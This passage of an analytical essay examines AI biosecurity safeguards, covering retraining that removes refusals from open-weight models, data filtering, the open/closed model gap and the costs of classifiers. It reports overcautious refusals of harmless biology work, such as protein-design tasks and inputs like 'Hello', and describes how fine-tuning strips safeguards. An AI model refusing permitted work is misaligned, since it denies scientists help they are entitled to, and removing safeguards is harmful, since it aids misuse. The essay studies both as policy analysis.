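| o3 | OpenAI's own four biology tests | One point better on tacit knowledge, worse on the other three |
| o3 | Four tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average |
| DeepSeek R1, an open model, with a browser | Four tests run with SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Human experts | Long written answers on making a biological threat | Better |
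| Human experts | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse |

The released version scored zero on the written answers because it refused every question. A developer relying on that score would have concluded that the model was harmless.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the larger model did not reach High even after this retraining. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the tests.

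The conclusion that the retrained model was below High depends on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was. OpenAI used o3 as a ceiling, much as Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 as a floor when deciding which later models needed stricter safeguards. But OpenAI hasn't shown how far below High o3 was, and the retrained model roughly equalled o3 on the SecureBio tests, so it may have been close to High. OpenAI also handled doubt differently for the two releases. It acted without definitive evidence for ChatGPT agent, which had safeguards ready, but decided that gpt-oss, for which no safeguard would hold, was below High. Both decisions could be right if ChatGPT agent was the more capable system, but a developer that wants to publish weights has a strong incentive to find that a model is not High.

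Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did, by using more data, better software around the model or further training on biology texts. But they didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added.

They also warn developers against relying only on comparisons with other open models. If each developer only had to show that its model was little better than the best one already available, open models could reach High in small steps without any single release standing out.

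### Teaching a model less biology

If retraining can undo refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved several of its biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

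O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, went much further and removed nearly all the relevant text. They trained small models from scratch and filtered the data in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. About 92% of the documents had too few of these terms to raise concern, and went straight into the training data.
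2. A classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the program had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On one set of questions about hazardous biology, their scores fell to chance.

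The filtered models also withstood much more retraining than models with protections added afterwards. Their scores on hazardous biology stayed low through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but had no such effect on filtering. Many businesses adapt open models to their own needs, and could remove a safeguard by accident.

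But 10,000 steps is not much work. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, although these are a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. This obstacle would stop a lone novice, but it may not stop an expert group, which could then publish the retrained model for everyone.

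O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models, when given a passage containing the answer, used it about as well as an unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if the user can already find the right document. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because models didn't help novices on the one task where every participant had the key paper. Yet novices often need help understanding a document or working out why an experiment failed, and a filtered model with a search tool might still provide some of that help.

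It's also unclear whether the results apply to the leading open models. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and weren't competitive even with other open models of that size. A much larger model might be able to infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The tests were multiple-choice questions about knowledge, so they provide little evidence about laboratory troubleshooting. Filtering is the most promising way to make an open model safer for novices to have, but nobody has shown that it would keep a 2026 frontier model below a novice threshold.

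### How far behind are the open models?

When a closed model crosses a threshold, an open one matches it soon after. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It had earlier estimated three months. Interconnects AI reports that the gap on the same index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1, but cautions that such comparisons use simple, standardised set-ups instead of the software people actually use the models in.

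How far open models lag behind depends on the subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the top open model. The UK AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months also covers only cyber tasks, so neither figure measures the gap in biology.

There appear to be no published measurements of biological capability in the leading open models of 2026, and it is unclear whether their makers apply a novice tier. The best evidence is older. Brent and McKelvey judged the guidance of three models accurate, and one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, was open. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, 13 of them open, from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the 18 were in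 its "yellow zone" for biology and chemistry, but said that further claims would require more detailed work. It recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in that zone, but the makers of the open models had already published the weights.

General capability is a rougher guide. If the average four-month lag holds, the best open model of May 2026 was about as capable as the best closed model of January, and therefore more capable than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which both launched with novice-tier safeguards in 2025. Anthropic compares new models with Opus 4, and by that standard the leading open models would belong in the novice tier too. The inference is weaker for other companies' models, which may have been trained on less biology, but it is hard to see how a developer that can't rule out that its own model has crossed the threshold could rule it out for these models.

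### Do safeguards only buy time?

If open models catch up with hosted ones within months, safeguards on the hosted models protect people only until then. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's framework, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that nobody knows how to make defences against misuse robust even on hosted models, and that they probably provide only "mitigation and time". Users switch to another model when one refuses, as the platform that resold access to Claude did.

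Righetti's figures allow a rough estimate of how many lives safeguards could save before open models catch up. In his scenario, a future AI system raises expected deaths from epidemics started by small groups by 12,000 a year. If safeguards prevented all of that increase until an equally capable open model appeared four months later, they would save 4,000 expected lives. A lag of seven months would raise that to 7,000. These savings would occur only once for each such advance in capability, and they would be smaller if attackers could get round the hosted safeguards. They are as uncertain as Righetti's estimates, but they are large compared with the cost of some classifiers.

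The lag between closed and open models is more useful if governments and companies spend it strengthening defences that don't depend on the model. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and call for broader investment in making society more resilient to biological threats. Such measures can be slow to take effect. The American policy on screening DNA orders, for example, takes eleven months to come into full effect, nearly three times the average lag. Four months is therefore too short to prepare if work starts only after a closed model has crossed the threshold, but long enough to finish work already under way. A developer's announcement of a crossing can also warn governments that open models will probably follow.

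If safeguards only delay misuse, we should expect less from them, but they are still worth keeping. A developer that removed its safeguards because a comparable open model was four months away would give up four months of protection without making anyone safer.

### OpenAI's clause on other developers' releases

OpenAI has left itself room to respond when other developers are less careful. In its 2025 framework, it says that another company might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, which would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

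- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause fits poorly with OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline. Under the baseline, rivals' releases don't affect whether a model is rated High, but under the clause they can weaken the safeguards that a High model must have.

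Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the framework. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governs its decisions.

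Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. He thinks the clause creates good incentives if everyone agrees on what counts as dangerous, because a reckless company would lose its advantage and OpenAI would be publicly drawing attention to that company's conduct. But he also thinks OpenAI could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially if the other company's model is much less capable. He wants OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it did. He would also require OpenAI to match all of the other company's protections and add more, with a trusted third party to check. Otherwise, two companies could each claim that the other was reckless.

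These changes would help with hosted models but not with open ones. Once users have removed an open model's refusals, it has no deployment safeguards left, so almost any protection OpenAI used would be stronger. Only the condition about overall risk would constrain OpenAI. To apply it, the company would have to estimate how many attackers would use its model instead of an open one, and nobody has the data to do that well. Anterola and colleagues prefer common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, so that a company feels less pressure to match its weakest rival. That would work only if the makers of open models adopted them too.

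OpenAI may change the clause when it rewrites the framework. Any new version will have to account for open models that match closed models released a few months earlier.

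## What it costs when the trigger fires on harmless capability

Even in the few months before open models catch up, safeguards on a hosted model cost money to run and hinder ordinary biology work. If the model could never have helped a novice do serious harm, they have no benefit.

A false alarm happens when the trigger fires on a model whose help could not lead to serious harm, whereas a wrongful refusal happens when a safeguard blocks a single harmless request, such as a student's question about vaccines. Either can happen without the other. Even when a model has crossed the threshold, its classifier will block some legitimate requests from virologists. After a false alarm, a perfect classifier would inconvenience no honest user, but the developer would still have to pay for it.

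Classifiers refuse some harmless requests by mistake, so a false alarm increases wrongful refusals. Let $R$ be the number of harmless requests a model receives in a year, $w_0$ the share it would refuse anyway, and $w_1$ the share it refuses once the safeguards are on. The safeguards add $R(w_1 - w_0)$ wrongful refusals. With an invented ten billion harmless requests and a rise of 0.05 percentage points, that is five million a year. The safeguards screen every user, although the trigger concerns only a few would-be attackers. Anthropic also applies them to every model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, so if the trigger fired wrongly on Opus 4, later models had unnecessary safeguards until one of them actually crossed the threshold.

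### The cost of running classifiers

Sharma and colleagues reported that their 2025 classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing power to run its models would pay another $237 million. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their two-stage 2026 design uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed for a large classifier to read everything. With a design like this, computing power is probably no longer the main expense of the safeguards.

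The 0.05% of requests that this design flagged is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If one request in a thousand came from a working biologist and the classifier blocked 40% of those, the blocked requests would make up only 0.04% of all traffic.

### How often models refuse harmless biology

Rates like that are realistic for some models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks in three versions, which differ mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or protein from a tightly controlled organism. It also has 15 openly harmful requests that any model should refuse. The table shows how often seven of the 19 models tested refused.

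| Model | Harmless human protein | Toxin or tightly controlled organism | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

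Some refusals in the third column are also wrongful, because those tasks had a legitimate research purpose. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, may be the start of an antidote. Refusal rates also depend on the type of work. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled, while refusals of the most dangerous tasks stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues conclude that Anthropic tightened its safeguards without catching anything more. The extra refusals are a drawback, but this test could not have shown a benefit, because the older model already refused all of the most dangerous tasks. The test also didn't include jailbreaks, which the tighter safeguards may have been meant to stop.

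Because a single refusal can end a long project, a model that refuses 7% of steps at random has only a 48% chance of getting through a ten-step analysis. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 research tasks adapted from published papers. One required molecules that bind a snake toxin, the kind of work that leads to antivenoms. The 16 combinations of model and software tested refused between 7% and 74% of the tasks. Most of the refusals came from filters that act before the model has reasoned about the request. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

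Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 fictional tasks with a real hazard hidden in the attached data, and nearly every system refused fewer of these than of the routine tasks. They infer that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" more than to the biology. But these filters exist mainly to stop novices, who are more likely to ask openly than to hide a hazard in a data file. Wintermute and colleagues say their routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that developers may reasonably differ on how many to refuse.

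A third test gives a rough idea of how many refusals the novice tier itself adds. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models had to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous, which is itself a safety task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had kept under its older safeguards, refused none of the sequences. Opus 4.8 refused to judge 6.6% of the harmless sequences and Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%, though they also refused about 76% and 83% of the toxins. The three models differ in other ways, so the stricter safeguards on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 may not explain the whole gap.

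SecureBio found much less of a problem in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions, of which 144 were harmless and deserved an answer. Almost all of the 52 models tested answered almost all the harmless questions, and the lowest score was 75%. Most wrongful refusals were of questions close to dangerous subjects.

The results differ partly because SecureBio included many older and smaller models. Weidener and colleagues also found that 13 of their 19 models refused fewer than 7% of the harmless tasks. The tasks differed too, since SecureBio asked questions while the other two groups asked models to do design work or carry out an analysis. A student who asks a question is therefore unlikely to be wrongly refused, but a scientist who asks one of the most heavily guarded models to design a protein may be wrongly refused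 many times.

### Scientists and clinicians

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, without the same blocks, for a restricted group. Fable 5's classifiers initially blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a weaker Claude model, which Anthropic knew would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic went beyond the novice tier because it was also worried about skilled actors, including state programmes, who can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The novice trigger therefore accounts for only part of the access biologists lost.

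*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to the weaker model, mostly science questions. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures mix two outcomes that affect users differently. A user whose question goes to the weaker model gets a somewhat worse answer, while one who gets a refusal has to start again elsewhere.

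Scientists complained soon after Fable 5 launched. In *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, reported that the model blocked inputs like "Hello". Text that the user never typed may have set off the classifiers, which read everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic did not immediately give figures for refusals, according to the article. Wrongly refusing even 1% of an estimated 18 to 30 million users would affect 180,000 to 300,000 people.

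OpenAI's users have similar complaints. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on the company's forum, a subscriber who uses its models for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning says that ordinary academic work has run into blocks for a second year. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes safeguards that restricted a question about vaccine design. These are individual accounts from people who had a reason to write, so they show what kinds of work safeguards disrupt but not how often.

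In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, although the company also says biology and medicine are where AI could do the most good.

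Biologists may also have to pay for blocked requests. According to the help page, Anthropic charges for a request that its biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, but not for one that its cybersecurity classifier blocks then. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology has one of its lowest rates of wrongful blocking. If the weaker model then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately.

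### Delay and engineering effort

A developer can avoid many wrongful refusals by building a precise classifier before releasing a model. Anthropic estimates that doing so for Fable 5 would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It used a broad classifier instead, so biologists faced most of the wrongful refusals while everyone else could use the model at once.

Making the classifier narrower took several weeks. Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic also has to test whether attackers can get past each new version. The company hasn't published how much staff time or money the work took.

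Access for vetted scientists has also been slow. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. In September, about three months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* still described wider enrolment as coming "soon". Unless the safeguards were necessary to prevent an attack, scientists went months without the best model for no benefit.

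### Indirect costs

People who spend their time narrowing a classifier for novices can't spend it investigating skilled users. All five cases of concern that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company concluded that guarding such work will require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", which a classifier can't get from a single request. But the same article cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said AI's chief threat was to lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. On that view, concentrating on novices is at least partly right. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their staff, so it is unclear how much time this takes from investigating skilled users.

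If a company treats every new model as possibly dangerous and no attack follows, people may also stop listening to its warnings, even though the safeguards might be why nothing happened. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* notes that Anthropic's September disclosure "met some skepticism". Outsiders have little evidence to check such warnings against. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* criticizes Anthropic for giving third parties a version of Mythos 5.1 to review for other dangers but disclosing no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks.

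Missing a real crossing of the threshold could damage trust much more than a false alarm. In *Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times), Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the Financial Times that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, and warned that a single disaster would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine.

Careful developers also lose customers. A biologist whom one model refuses can switch to another, as Weidener and colleagues' results show, and so can an attacker. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of SecureBio's dangerous questions. Safeguards therefore cost developers revenue when users leave, and they prevent less harm when rival models are permissive. A false alarm makes this worse, because the company loses business to competitors without making anyone safer.

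### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards cost $200 million a year, including computing power, staff, lost customers and scientists' lost time. They avert $5 billion of expected harm a year if the model has truly crossed the threshold, and none if it hasn't. By the earlier break-even rule, they are worth having if the chance of a crossing is above $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4%.

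The $5 billion estimate assumes that a novice who gets enough help from the model can complete the rest of the project. But a model may reach the threshold on knowledge tests while a lack of materials or manual skill still stops nearly everyone, in which case the averted harm is proportionally smaller. The table shows how likely a crossing must be for the safeguards to be worth their cost, at two cost levels.

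| Chance that other obstacles still stop novices | Harm averted after a crossing | Break-even at $200 million a year | Break-even at $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 billion | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | $1 billion | 20% | 5% |
| 96% | $200 million | 100% | 25% |
| 99% | $50 million | Never pays | 100% |

A developer that puts the chance of a crossing at 30% should pay $200 million for safeguards if it thinks the other obstacles are 80% likely to hold, but not if it thinks they are 96% likely to. People who agree about a model's knowledge can therefore disagree about its safeguards because they have different views of what happens in the laboratory. As the last column shows, cutting the cost of safeguards by three-quarters strengthens the case for them as much as quadrupling the harm they avert.

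Safeguards would bring a much larger benefit in Righetti's scenario for a future AI system, which has 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Preventing all of them would be worth $120 billion a year at an assumed $10 million per life, so the safeguards would be worth their cost if the chance that the system has such an effect were above 0.17%. That threshold would rise to 0.5% if an open model matched the system after four months and the developer kept paying for safeguards for the whole year. But the 2025 models in Active Site's laboratory trial produced far less uplift than he assumed.

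The cost could also be far higher than $200 million if blocked research delays new medicines. If it were $1 billion a year and the averted harm were still $5 billion, the break-even chance would rise from 4% to 20%. Nobody seems to have estimated this loss for any model. Developers aren't well placed to weigh it either, because they pay for computing power and lose customers, while slower research harms patients and the public gets most of the benefit of a prevented attack.

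### Reducing the cost of caution

Developers can make classifiers narrower without making them weaker, at least up to a point. Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a list of harmless subjects as well as harmful ones was over 40% more robust, and that adding the subjects it wrongly blocked to the harmless list reduced wrongful refusals. During three months of testing by SecureBio, Google added filters that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions by almost 30%, while the model kept answering harmless ones as before.

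Wintermute and colleagues hope that agents can examine the biology themselves instead of reacting to keywords. When asked to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they were given the task without being asked to judge it. The gain and the sample are both small, and the models still missed most of the hazards.

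A classifier can't separate two people who ask the same question for different reasons. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that, for such requests, a developer has to know who is asking. Under the scheme in SecureBio's benchmark, models should refuse the most dangerous questions from everyone, answer dual-use research questions only for verified researchers, and answer everything else. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Amodei has suggested relying on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous material, which would suit large companies better than independent researchers or teachers. The OpenAI forum user doesn't accept vetted access as the answer to blocks on ordinary academic work.

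A developer can also respond in steps. OpenAI says it can delay a release, limit who may use a model or switch off particular features. A developer can also have the model answer in general terms, or pass a request to a weaker model as Anthropic does. Responding in steps is useful because the cheapest safeguards often prevent the most harm. In the invented example, suppose a basic set of safeguards costs $40 million and averts $3 billion in harm after a crossing, while the rest cost $160 million and avert another $2 billion. The basic set is worth its cost if the chance of a crossing is above 1.3%, but the rest are worth theirs only if it is above 8%. A developer that puts the chance at 5% should therefore adopt only the basic set, even though the whole package would pass the 4% test.

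Finally, a developer that has said what evidence would end the precaution could also set a date for reviewing it. With a review after a year, a false alarm would cause a year of wrongful refusals instead of continuing indefinitely. The review would need new evidence, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Financial Times that laboratory experiments in biology are "costly and slow". But they are cheap compared with the safeguards in this example, which cost $200 million a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and one with 900 participants would cost about $11 million if the cost rose in proportion. Such a trial would pay for itself if it had a 6% chance of correctly ending a false alarm one year sooner, provided the risk of wrongly dropping a needed safeguard stayed small.
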